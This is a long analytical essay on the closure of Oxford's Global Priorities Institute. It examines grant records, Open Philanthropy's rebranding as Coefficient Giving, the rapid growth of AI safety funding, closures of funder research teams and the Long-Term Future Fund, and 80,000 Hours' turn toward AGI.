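The only account from inside GPI that discusses its funding is a comment on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. In the thread under the Global Priorities Institute's (2024) announcement, *New Global Priorities Institute research agendas*, a commenter named lilly asked how GPI could widen its scope on what looked like a shrinking budget. She noted that Open Philanthropy had made large grants to GPI roughly every six months from August 2022 to October 2023 but had listed none since. GPI had not run its doctoral fellowship that year, and her impression was that it had paused postdoctoral hiring.

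Vivalt answered the next day, 1 December 2024. She disclosed that she had resigned for personal reasons and that Bales would be acting director. She agreed that funding was "not as free as it was previously" and that this meant some different decisions at the margin, but said the question gave a misleading picture. She said that GPI had other funders, that grants could pay for activities many years ahead, and that the dates on Open Philanthropy's website did not match when GPI applied for or received the money.

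She wrote that the fellowship had stopped because it took an enormous amount of researchers' time at one point in the year and most of the benefit came from a few outstanding participants; saving money was a side benefit. Doctoral students in economics often take six years to finish, so GPI could run the programme less often, choose more strictly and still reach most of the best candidates.

She attributed the wider agenda to a change of strategy. GPI had made a few hires in AI and psychology, and it now wanted to guide researchers elsewhere as much as its own staff. In economics and psychology GPI had only "stubs", and most of the research it supported took place at other universities. She took this as a sign that the field had matured.

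Vivalt knew GPI's finances far better than the commenter did, and the grant dates support her on one point. The gap in awards was then 13 months, shorter than the 14-month gaps before the 2021 and 2022 awards. Her explanation of the fellowship is also specific enough to be believable. The commenter accepted the correction and apologized.

Vivalt still had an interest in how the institute's finances were seen. A director who writes publicly that money is running out may frighten off donors and job candidates, and a director who has left still cares about the colleagues who stay. Her admission that funding had tightened went against that interest, so it is the most reliable part of her reply. She did not say how much funding had tightened. She said she would not correct every inaccuracy, and she did not address the point about postdoctoral hiring. That hiring may have mattered more than the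 fellowship, because most of the institute's staff were on fixed terms.

Vivalt's claim about maturity is harder to accept as an explanation for the closure, and she did not offer it as one, since she was describing an institute that expected to carry on. If most global priorities research happens at other universities, GPI's own postdocs matter less, but someone still has to run the workshops, invite the visitors and tell a scattered group of academics what the others are doing. Vivalt expected this outside engagement to become GPI's main source of impact, and it ended with the institute unless another body took it over. It would also be odd to appoint an interim director to an institute already set to close, so either nobody had made the decision by December 2024 or Vivalt was not free to mention it.

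In the same thread, another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, objected that the new agendas put too much effort into improving human judgement, when improving the judgement of AI systems was more urgent and easier. Vivalt replied that he could well have a point and asked him to say more. Gooen gave the example of Amanda Askell, who had moved from philosophy to machine learning and was shaping the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He was in effect arguing that a good philosopher could now do more inside an AI company than at an institute like GPI.

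### A new grant elsewhere in Oxford

In March 2025, four months before GPI closed, Open Philanthropy funded a new programme in technical AI governance at another Oxford group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* records a grant of £4,251,555, or about $5.4 million, over four years. Technical AI governance is technical analysis that helps governments and others govern AI, for example by working out how an inspector could verify that a company had kept to a limit on computing power. The programme was to support postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty.

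The two events could reflect a single decision to replace foundational research with AI policy work, but the public record does not establish that they do. The same funder paid for much the same kinds of people at the same university, and the new grant was larger than any single award it had made to GPI.

But the record would probably look like this without any such committee. Open Philanthropy's last award to GPI came 17 months before the new grant, and the new grant came from its programme on risks from advanced AI, which had never funded GPI. Open Philanthropy's total giving grew by more than half in 2025, so it did not have to take money from one group to pay the other. The amounts also differ, since the new programme receives about $1.4 million a year, while Open Philanthropy's awards to GPI averaged about $2.4 million for each year the institute existed. Showing a transfer would require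 something like a rejected application from GPI or a memo in which staff weighed the two against each other, and neither is public.

Despite its experience with FHI's unspent millions, Open Philanthropy committed four years of money in 2025 for research posts at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. A general reluctance to fund Oxford therefore cannot explain the lack of new grants to GPI. Reluctance to fund research in the Faculty of Philosophy still could, because the AI Governance Initiative belongs to the Oxford Martin School and does not depend on the faculty to manage its hiring.

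## Grant records: where the money went, 2017 to 2026

Open Philanthropy's last listed grant to GPI dates from October 2023. Between 2024 and 2026 the same funder, renamed Coefficient Giving during that period, increased its yearly commitments to AI safety about sixfold. That growth came from a larger budget, so the grant records don't support the conclusion that the money GPI lost went to AI work. They can't rule it out either, because they are incomplete enough that a grant the size of GPI's could be missing from them.

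### From $9 million to over $1 billion a year

The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that total spending on AI safety in 2017 was about $9 million, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (McAleese, 2023). 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruism spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. Using grant databases, McAleese counted about $73 million in AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

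In September 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that it had committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

| Year | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $9 million | All spending on AI safety | McAleese |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Effective altruism's spending on AI safety | McAleese |
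| 2022 | About $73 million | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants | McAleese |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351 million | As for 2024 | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion (expected) | As for 2024 | Coefficient Giving |

In its March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving said its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because its staff might spend their time creating new organisations instead of enlarging existing ones. Six months later, it expected the total to nearly triple.

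The totals for 2024 to 2026 cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". Fieldbuilding includes courses, mentoring and career grants, and security presumably includes protecting AI models from theft. That description doesn't mention AI policy, and no separate figure for it seems to be public. The totals may still include some policy funding, because the head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team was one of the two people who recommended a grant that Coefficient Giving uses to illustrate its growth. That grant gives $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A Coefficient Giving job advert gives a different total for 2026, around $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together, with AI policy included. Either the forecast rose after the advert appeared or the two figures count different things.

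The best clue to the scale of the policy work is another advert, Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, which states that each new policy grantmaker should allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. The roles are on a new team for American AI policy, which Coefficient Giving has separated from its older governance team. The older team now concentrates on international policy. Policy spending is therefore large and probably growing, but nobody outside Coefficient Giving can say how fast.

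Funding for technical research is easier to trace. It grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. If the wider totals include all of this funding, its share of them rose from 27 to 45 per cent, and it accounted for about 60 per cent of their growth.

Some of this was catching up. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, the funder's chief executive, Berger (2025), called the 2024 rate of technical spending too slow. He blamed difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with earlier technical grants, and thought the funder had been slow to notice that better AI models were making the research more productive. Measuring from 2024, a year when the funder thinks it spent too slowly, therefore exaggerates how far its priorities have changed.

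### The collapse of FTX

The Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began making grants in February 2022 and closed that November when FTX went bankrupt. McAleese estimates that it gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August, equal to 44 per cent of what Open Philanthropy gave in the whole year. Many recipients of later grants had to return the money. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of Open Philanthropy's review of 2023, the funder had to cope with the gaps the Future Fund left and a 50 per cent fall in assets, since recovered.

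FTX's collapse could therefore explain why an institute ran short of money in 2023, whatever donors thought of its work. GPI does not fit this explanation well, because Open Philanthropy made two awards to it that year. Those awards may have been partly meant to replace other donors' money, though there is no public record of this. When GPI closed in July 2025, the field had far more money than before the collapse, so the collapse can't be the main reason nobody kept it open.

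### What the grants pay for

In September 2025 the funder granted $28,675,000 over three years to FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation founded in 2022. It was one of the funder's larger grants of the year. According to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, which reproduces the funder's entry, the money was for a bigger technical research team, an internship and fellowship programme, and a governance team. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the organisation's announcement, says FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, support over 20 fellows annually and hold three alignment workshops a year instead of two. Its new governance researchers would develop ways to verify AI companies' safety claims. At full size, FAR.AI would have about twice as many researchers as GPI had in early 2022.

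Many smaller grants came through open calls. Early in 2025 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for technical AI safety research and planned to spend at least $40 million within a few months. It explains that it had come to think a lack of money and people had replaced a lack of useful research paradigms as the main limit on progress in technical safety. That judgement concerns the marginal value of basic thinking within technical AI safety and implies nothing about whether population ethics has run out of useful questions.

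In 2024 the funder launched its first call for AI governance proposals, which covered six subject areas. A later round closed on 25 January 2026. Berger described policy progress in 2024 as disappointing, since California's governor had vetoed a major AI safety bill and an organised lobby had formed against regulation, whereas technical research was becoming more fruitful.

The 2026 grants are much larger. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, almost as much as it committed to the whole category in 2024. It recommended over $70 million across two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. It also approved an initial $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman will set up to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

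On 9 September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a public call for people to found new AI safety organisations. *Project Tailwind* argues that aviation has accident investigators and finance has independent auditors, while AI had nothing comparable until recently. The funder is also using talent scouts, a referral bounty and pitch days to find founders, because it believes talented people are scarcer than money.

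Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three sizes of Tailwind grant. Founders can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over nine to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation over the next 18 to 36 months. An outstanding founding team or an established organisation could receive $20 million to more than $200 million. Open Philanthropy's grants to GPI total no more than $20 million, the maximum for a grant of the middle size.

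Tailwind automatically discards proposals that are not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI. This would presumably exclude a plan for a new institute on population ethics but could allow a plan to study how AI systems might take power. Another Coefficient Giving team still takes general applications for work that serves its goals on global catastrophic risks, so Tailwind's filter doesn't prove that the funder has stopped considering foundational research.

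### Other donors

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of grantmakers from the charitable funding platform Manifund, includes estimates that add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some money appears twice, and many of the figures are guesses. Coefficient Giving's share of the total falls from 72 per cent to 54 per cent, so other donors' grants seem to be growing even faster than its own.

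Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, directed over $75 million in 2025. More than $60 million of that went to AI, over twice its 2024 figure. Longview had earlier given a lower total for 2025, over $50 million for more than 50 projects, probably because the year's accounts were not yet complete. Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the private fund of that name raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations for work ranging from engineering to advocacy.

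A new name in a list of funders can be backed by an existing donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.3 million in grants in 2025, when the investor Jaan Tallinn was its only funder. Its main round in 2026 recommended $63.1 million, of which Tallinn provided $34.1 million and Dustin Moskovitz $29 million. Moskovitz, whose foundation is already Coefficient Giving's main donor, therefore provided roughly the whole increase. Smaller funds have also narrowed their scope. EA Funds, for example, replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund.

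The largest documented new source is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI. In June 2026 it said it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes model safety, biological and cyber defences, and the effects of AI on young people. According to Manifund, it had not published a list of recipients by 1 November. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised computing power that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, but this cannot be used to pay researchers' salaries.

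Funders also expect gifts from people made rich by the AI boom. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a wave of new donations but says it is unclear how much will come or when. The prospect of this money gives funders a reason to build organisations that could use it, but does not show what the new donors will want to support.

### A smaller share without a cut

If Open Philanthropy had kept giving GPI as much each year as it did in 2023, GPI would have received about $5.6 million a year.

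| Year | AI commitments | $5.6 million as a percentage of them | Amount needed to stay at 3.3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | 3.3 | $5.6 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | 1.6 | $11.7 million |
| 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6 | $33 million |

The ratio falls almost sixfold even though this hypothetical GPI loses no funding. To keep the ratio at 3.3 per cent, GPI would have needed $33 million in 2026, nearly double the total it actually received from Open Philanthropy. It could hardly have hired good philosophers and economists that quickly, and its supporters would not have wanted it to try. GPI's awards were not AI grants, so these percentages compare separate budgets.

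Open Philanthropy's other causes also shrank as a share of its giving, though most received more money than before. By McAleese's count, AI safety made up about 12 per cent of all its giving up to 2023. In 2025 the AI category made up about a third, which left about two thirds for everything else, down from 88 per cent.

GPI lost its $5.6 million a year, and growth in the AI budget alone cannot explain that loss.

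### What the records leave out

Most of these totals count commitments, which can differ greatly from spending in the same year. Suppose a funder pays a laboratory $10 million a year through annual grants, then switches in 2026 to a single three-year grant of $30 million. The recorded total jumps from $10 million to $30 million in 2026, then falls to zero in 2027 and 2028, while the laboratory's income stays the same. FAR.AI's grant is worth about $9.6 million a year, and the Redwood grant about $35 million. Much of the $1 billion for 2026 will pay for work in 2027 and later. A commitment can also go unspent, as FHI's did, or fail, as the Future Fund's did.

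Public lists are incomplete too. Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's grants database omits its awards to Resolution, Redwood and the mathematicians' institute. These awards total at least $240 million, about as much as all the 2026 grants the database listed under the funder's main AI fund. Entries also change after publication. In two weeks the 2025 total for another fund, which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly, fell from $97 million to $85 million, a drop twice the size of GPI's awards from 2023. The total apparently fell because staff had re-dated or reclassified grants.

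According to Berger, the database also generally leaves out money that the funder directs on behalf of donors other than Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving put that money at over $200 million for 2025. GPI could therefore have received an award after October 2023 that the database doesn't show, though this is not very likely, given that the institute closed.

Grant labels can also mislead, because an AI budget can include foundational research. Longview Philanthropy's AI team runs a Digital Sentience Fund, which supports philosophical and empirical work on the wellbeing of AI systems. In a discussion under Longview's statement, a commenter endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but not the Digital Sentience Fund. He expected the latter to pay for miscellaneous research into whether AI systems are conscious, and thought people should instead start from the far future and work backwards. The fund's manager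 shared the long-term aim but thought broad philosophical work was among the best ways to pursue it. They disagreed about the value of foundational research, but a table of AI grants would count the money as AI spending either way.

Searching for the word "foundational" would not isolate grants for foundational research, since FAR.AI uses it for its own technical research. Some AI work is also misclassified, because the funder filed the grants that produced GPI's papers on AI under other headings.

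### New money or diverted money

A rough calculation suggests that Coefficient Giving's AI funding did not grow at the expense of its other causes as a whole. Its total giving rose by more than 50 per cent, to over $1 billion in 2025, so the increase was at least $333 million, a third of $1 billion. The AI category grew by $183 million. If both figures count grants in the same way, giving outside that category rose by at least $150 million.

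Funding for the other causes kept growing in 2026. Coefficient Giving announced its largest grant ever, $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, co-funded with the charity evaluator GiveWell. It also started a $165 million fund to help poorer countries adapt their health systems to cuts in foreign aid. Its biosecurity commitments reached $65 million in 2025 and passed $150 million by September 2026.

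None of this shows that funding for foundational research also grew, and the funder publishes no total for it. But that funding had been too small to finance the expansion of AI work. Open Philanthropy's listed grants to FHI and GPI total about $38 million over the lifetimes of both institutes. At the rate Coefficient Giving expected for 2026, it would commit that much to AI work in two weeks.

By 2025 the funder could easily have afforded to renew GPI's support at its old level, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain why that support ended.

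AI could still have displaced foundational research by taking up the funder's staff time. In the recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of Coefficient Giving's AI staff estimates that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account. When staff are that scarce, a $5 million proposal from philosophers competes for the same weeks of staff time as a $50 million one from an alignment laboratory, and may go unfunded even though the funder could easily afford both.

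## Why funders closed their own research teams and funds

Coefficient Giving's shortage of staff time also contributed to its decision in mid-2025 to wind down a research team meant to compare its work on different global catastrophic risks. Later that year, a second research team dissolved as its members left for other jobs. Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main donor, had already withdrawn from several small areas in 2024. In August 2026, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to longtermist projects, announced that they were closing it. In their public explanations of all these decisions, the people involved talked mostly about organisation and hardly at all about the worth of the research, though each had reasons to be tactful.

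### Coefficient Giving's two research teams

In October 2023, Jason Schukraft took questions from job candidates in a public session, *AMA*. He led Open Philanthropy's recently launched cause prioritisation team for global catastrophic risks, a term the funder uses mainly for risks from advanced AI and engineered pandemics. Schukraft described several projects for comparing AI grants with biosecurity grants, and a large batch of rough cost-effectiveness calculations. The results depended heavily on assumptions about such things as AI timelines and the probability of catastrophe, and Open Philanthropy had no agreed position on either. One idea was to survey senior staff periodically on their views.

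Two senior staff members who differ in those beliefs could accept the same calculation and still want to fund different things. Suppose the risk from pandemics is 1 per cent, a $10 million biosecurity grant removes one thousandth of it, and a $10 million AI grant removes one ten-thousandth of the risk from AI. The AI grant then prevents twice as much risk as the biosecurity grant if the risk from AI is 20 per cent, but half as much if it is 5 per cent.

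When Open Philanthropy advertised for a managing director to run the whole division, which then had about 45 staff, it still listed oversight of cause prioritisation and evaluation among the duties. It then ended the team without a public announcement. Ozzie Gooen, the commenter who had pressed GPI to do more on the judgement of AI systems, heard about it later and wrote on the EA Forum that he was a bit sad.

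David Bernard, an economist who led the team in its last year, replied that it "never really achieved product-market fit", a business term for making something customers want. The team's customers were the grantmaking teams, which had wide remits, more expertise and better contacts than the researchers, so they had little need for outsiders to tell them what to prioritise. The researchers ended up helping them with various projects and trying to improve how they evaluated grants. Bernard conceded that, despite its name, the team had not really done cause prioritisation as most people would understand it. The division's leaders decided that the arrangement would not answer their most important strategic questions, and that the researchers' time would be more useful elsewhere.

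Bernard said that a separate prioritisation team works better in global health, where researchers can get more out of reading a new literature and building quantitative models. The funder's hiring supports his account. In spring 2026 it was expanding its global health prioritisation team, and according to *Coefficient Giving is hiring Research Fellows and Strategy*, the new staff would help choose and launch global health funds of more than $100 million each. The funder probably still believed in comparing causes, but it seems to have concluded that the method suited global health better than AI.

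The judgement about staff time is also easy to believe. A new grantmaker could plausibly direct more than $100 million in the first year, by the higher figure in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A researcher would need to improve a great many grants to match that. Bernard is now a programme officer on the team that builds up the field, so in his case the funder exchanged a researcher for a grantmaker.

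New management may have mattered too. Going by the dates in Coefficient Giving's September 2026 update, Emily Oehlsen, who runs the division, took charge of its grantmaking around March 2025. The team ended a few months later. A new manager who inherits a struggling team has less reason to defend it than the person who set it up. The division was also making big internal changes to speed up its work and cut bureaucracy, according to Lawsen's *More on Deferral*, a recruiting post for its AI governance team.

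The second team, Worldview Investigations, had studied the large questions behind the funder's AI strategy, such as when transformative AI might arrive. Bernard said it ended in the second half of 2025 because its members left for other high-impact roles, not because leadership decided to close it. One example he gave was "Joe", evidently Joe Carlsmith, one of the strategists whose departure the chief executive's letter also records. But managers who badly wanted to keep the team would have recruited replacements, and apparently they did not, or could not. Bernard concluded that the division no longer had much dedicated capacity for pure research, although he added that grantmaking there is close to research in practice.

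Another commenter asked Gooen whether any of this showed that Coefficient Giving was doing less prioritisation than before, or that it should be doing more. Gooen accepted that the evidence was weak. He thought the funder was probably getting better overall, but that some large projects comparing catastrophic risks would need a team, and he could not see who else would take them on. He also thought the subject had received too little investigation.

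Bernard's account strengthens the commenter's doubt. If the team was not really comparing causes, the funder cannot have lost much of that work by closing it, but it had also been getting little of it in the years when its AI budget began to grow quickly. The grantmaking teams can compare one AI project with another better than any outsider, but they are less able to judge whether the next $50 million should go to AI or to biosecurity, because each team knows mainly its own field and has an interest in the answer.

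### What Coefficient Giving has rebuilt

Bernard wrote that the leaders were considering alternatives but had not decided on any. By June 2026 they had chosen one, and Coefficient Giving's *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)* advertised for a senior researcher to work directly with the heads of the division, perhaps with a small team to follow. The researcher would work on questions close to those the old team was supposed to answer: how good a grant must be to deserve funding, how the division should revise its view of AI timelines, and how to divide scarce staff among its teams. Coefficient Giving admitted that it lacked the time or specialised knowledge to answer many of them well.

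It also wanted researchers for its new Short Timelines Special Projects team, led by Claire Zabel, which does work that looks especially important if transformative AI comes soon. Some would look for ways to spend billions of dollars at once. Others would study which physical technologies advanced AI might lead to, including self-replicating machines and space probes. Sandberg had done somewhat similar research at FHI on the physical limits of civilisation.

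The new jobs offer less freedom than those at FHI did. Coefficient Giving wants the senior researcher to respond to the organisation's needs instead of pursuing "a more open-ended research agenda". It discourages applications from people who would rather go off and work on one question for a year, or who mainly want to publish. That rules out most of what GPI's philosophers did. The salaries of up to $416,000 are strong evidence that Coefficient Giving values strategic research, at least when someone needs the answer.

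The funder can still pay other people to do the foundational research that it no longer employs anyone to do. Since it changed its name in November 2025, it has had a Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, whose scope includes foundational and cross-cutting work on these risks. The fund's description doesn't show how much it spends on that work.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller. It belonged to EA Funds, which is part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and it took applications from anyone. According to EA Funds, it had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. EA Funds announced a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, on 11 August 2026, according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). The old managers announced the closure the same day.

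Caleb Parikh, who led the old fund, gave his reasons for closing it in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026), though he said his colleagues might not share all of them. When the fund started, few others made grants in AI safety. Since then, other grantmakers have set up large programmes for technical research, policy, field-building and people changing careers, and new grantmakers regularly came to his team for advice. The Next Web reports that the OpenAI Foundation alone plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, though much of that is for causes other than AI safety, such as disease prevention.

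He and the other managers also felt they had more valuable things to do than grantmaking. He thought the field had a greater need for people who notice important, underrated considerations and act on them quickly than for more hours of grant evaluation. Coefficient Giving's recruiters share the common view that evaluation hours are the main need. In his view, full-time grantmakers are badly placed to notice and act on such considerations because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, and their past commitments make it hard to change direction. The old fund had therefore relied on part-time managers who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded.

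Noticing what others have missed was more or less the purpose of FHI. If Parikh, the departing grantmaker, is right about what is scarce, then some research without an immediate use could be worth more now than when money was short. Parikh did not draw that conclusion himself; he wanted better-informed grantmakers rather than more philosophers.

Parikh's remaining reason was legal and institutional friction. Most grants caused no trouble, but many of those that excited him most went to individuals, for-profit companies, or work close to policy advocacy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Parikh noticed that he was starting to limit himself to grants the Centre could easily handle. He called this a reasonable tradeoff for the Centre, but not one he wanted to make himself. FHI's staff had made similar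 complaints about Oxford, with much less goodwill.

EA Funds also dropped the fund's name, which none of these reasons required. Parikh thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should not inherit a reputation it had not earned. His team split the remaining money, about $3.7 million, between existing applications and longtermist projects (roughly $2.8 million) and starting the new fund ($0.9 million).

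### From a longtermist remit to an AI remit

The old fund could support anything likely to improve the long-run future. The new one, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, concentrates "almost exclusively on AI and its implications". Most grants will be for technical AI safety and AI governance, typically between $10,000 and $150,000. The fund will support work on biosecurity or nuclear weapons only where it overlaps with AI, because EA Funds sees fewer opportunities in those areas and has little expertise in them. EA Funds will also consider work on digital sentience and on what a flourishing future would look like, but expects to make few such grants.

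This changes less than the names suggest. Parikh wrote that the old fund had been mostly about AI for several years. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, said much the same in *Lightcone Commons* (2026), but added that it still occasionally funded work on other existential risks, such as engineered pandemics. People with projects on nuclear war or population ethics can no longer apply, but they may have had little chance of a grant before.

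EA Funds narrowed its focus in this way because it thinks there will soon be more money for AI than organisations can use. The arrival of other funders does not explain the choice, since it would be a good reason to leave AI safety to them and fund the subjects they neglect. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to what people intend to give away. It also argues that larger funders seldom make first grants of $25,000, which can decide whether a pilot project happens at all. If so, other funders had not replaced the old fund as fully as Parikh's first reason suggests, at least for very small grants.

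Most of the old fund's remaining money was to go through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka had just started. Its participants are funders, who supply money, and evaluators, who recommend how to spend it. Each lists projects in the order they would fund them, and funders can also follow particular evaluators. When two funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one has $9 million and the other $3 million, and both want a project to receive at least $100,000, they pay $75,000 and $25,000 respectively. If the smaller funder thinks the project should get $140,000, it pays the last $40,000 alone.

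Habryka expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million, with about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were among the other donors. Habryka guessed that most of the money would go to AI, but the platform has no list of permitted subjects and no funder can veto another's grant. A proposal in foundational research would need support from only one funder, or from one evaluator whom a funder trusts. Such a proposal therefore has a small chance of funding through the platform, and much less of a chance at the Transformative AI Fund.

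Habryka was a manager of the fund and the founder of the platform that was to receive most of its money. To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, Lightcone waived its usual fees of 3 per cent for the platform and 2 per cent for evaluators. A commenter welcomed this but said that the choice of grant recipients was a more serious conflict in such a small field, because many of them would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. This is a fair criticism of the whole field, and of small academic funds too.

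### The areas that Good Ventures left

*An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) announced on 14 June 2024 that Good Ventures was leaving a handful of "sub-causes". Good Ventures said these made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grants and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole programme and expected to keep increasing its giving elsewhere. It also said the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff.

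Five per cent of Good Ventures' giving can be a lot of money to a small field. Judging by Coefficient Giving's later totals, Good Ventures gave very roughly $550 million in 2024. Five per cent of that is about $27 million, nearly five times what GPI received from Open Philanthropy in 2023.

Neither organisation published a list of the areas. A participant in the public discussion that followed named wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, research on digital minds, and gene editing, and thought the list was nearly complete for animals but perhaps not for other subjects. Berger confirmed only digital minds, which he described as a possible new area his staff had wanted to explore. Habryka understood the policy to exclude much of the rationalist community, a network interested in reasoning and AI risk that formed around the website LessWrong. Moskovitz acknowledged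 in reply that he had defined the exclusions in broad terms.

According to the update of 1 October 2025, Good Ventures was again willing to consider research on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of proposals in right-of-centre AI policy and in a few smaller areas, including macrostrategy and futurism, case by case, so it must have been more restrictive about these before. The restrictions covered AI policy as well as foundational research, which does not fit the idea that Good Ventures was simply moving money from one to the other.

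Good Ventures' selectiveness about macrostrategy may help explain what happened to GPI. It lasted from some point in or after June 2024 until about October 2025, and GPI's four-year grant ran out in the middle of that period. However, no public record shows that Good Ventures put GPI in the restricted category. Open Philanthropy made its last award to GPI eight months before the announcement, and FHI closed two months before it.

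Good Ventures' stated reason was that its leaders were stretched too thin. Some readers doubted this, since research on digital minds would not obviously take more of a donor's time than research on technical AI safety. Habryka suspected that lack of time was a polite way of saying that Moskovitz and Tuna either did not value the work or disliked being associated with it. Moskovitz replied that he generally thought all of it valuable in expectation. At first he partly accepted the point about reputation, saying that the costs fell on effective altruism as a whole, but he withdrew that statement when he felt readers had misunderstood it. He preferred to talk about attention, stress, political influence and the work of defending grants he did not fully believe in, which he found more limiting than money.

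Moskovitz's example of insect welfare goes further than the official statement because it expresses doubt about the value of the work, even if he didn't call it that. He had thought for a long time about whether to fund it instead of work for chickens, cows or pigs, and nobody had yet convinced him. He also said that he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to fund whatever it recommended, and that he felt responsible for what his money eventually paid for.

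### How far to believe the explanations

Bernard reported that his colleagues could do more good in other jobs, and Parikh said the same about himself and his team. Both were judging marginal value, not foundational research in general. Moskovitz came closest to doubting the worth of a subject, in his case insects. Nobody explained why Good Ventures had been selective about macrostrategy, the restriction most relevant to foundational research.

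Organisational reasons were more prominent. The expansion of the global health team and the new research jobs fit Bernard's account well, so his reasons have some support beyond his own word. Parikh is the only source for his account of the friction and for his remark that, as he understood it, EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism were working on smoother procedures. Reputation came up mainly in the discussion of Good Ventures, although Parikh also mentioned it as a risk that the Centre had to manage.

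Bernard had nothing obvious to gain by admitting that his own team had not worked, which makes the admission more credible. But when he wrote, he still worked for Coefficient Giving under the leaders who had closed the team. If he thought they had closed it too soon, or had never told the researchers clearly what they wanted, he could not easily have said so in public.

Parikh planned to advise the new fund after he left, and he had just asked donors to accept that a quarter of their remaining money would go to it. He had good reason to describe his difficulties with the Centre as a matter of taste rather than a fault his successor would inherit. He also had some interest in presenting the closure as good stewardship, because he was explaining himself to people who had given money for the long-term future.

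Good Ventures had the most reason to keep its views private. It hoped other donors would step in, and a donor who publicly calls a grantee's work worthless can ruin the grantee's chances with all of them. Moskovitz also said he would not explain individual decisions, because critics used each new detail for further attacks. The return to digital minds and macrostrategy about 16 months later suggests that he and Tuna had not dismissed these subjects, but they may equally have changed their minds as AI improved.

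Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore digital minds, but the donors would not fund it. While the restrictions lasted, the lack of a grant in one of these areas could reflect the donors' wishes rather than how valuable the researchers and grantmakers who studied the subject thought it was.

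## Career advice and the movement of researchers

80,000 Hours influences people's careers but makes no research grants, so its shift of focus to AGI in March 2025 took no money from any institute. Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 cites the 2024 EA Survey, a poll of people involved in effective altruism, in which 59 per cent of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved, more than named anything else. An adviser with that reach could leave foundational research short of recruits even if no funder decided against it. Whether this has happened is hard to establish because, although 80,000 Hours' advice is well documented, there is very little evidence about who changed jobs as a result.

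### What 80,000 Hours decided

80,000 Hours gave three reasons for the decision. It thought that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, that people could still influence the outcome because governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms, and that it was well placed to help more people do so. 80,000 Hours already believed that AI was the most important problem, and these reasons do not establish that. They are reasons to act soon, since a civil servant who starts after the rules are in place can do less.

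In his announcement, Bowerman supported the first reason partly with a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus. A commenter objected that an AI could meet the forecast's definition of AGI by passing some tests of coding and general knowledge and assembling a complicated model car, without ever doing a job that takes days or weeks. Bowerman agreed that the forecast was a mediocre proxy, but he had included it mainly to show how far expectations had moved. By a colleague's account, the forecast date moved from about 2057 to 2030 in three years.

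80,000 Hours ended nearly all its research on careers outside AI. It told readers to expect no new articles on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future, and planned to devote about 80 per cent of its podcast releases over the next two years to AI. It kept its old articles online, though less prominently, and still listed jobs in other fields if they met a higher standard. It also went ahead with a general career guide, which was nearly finished and had a publisher.

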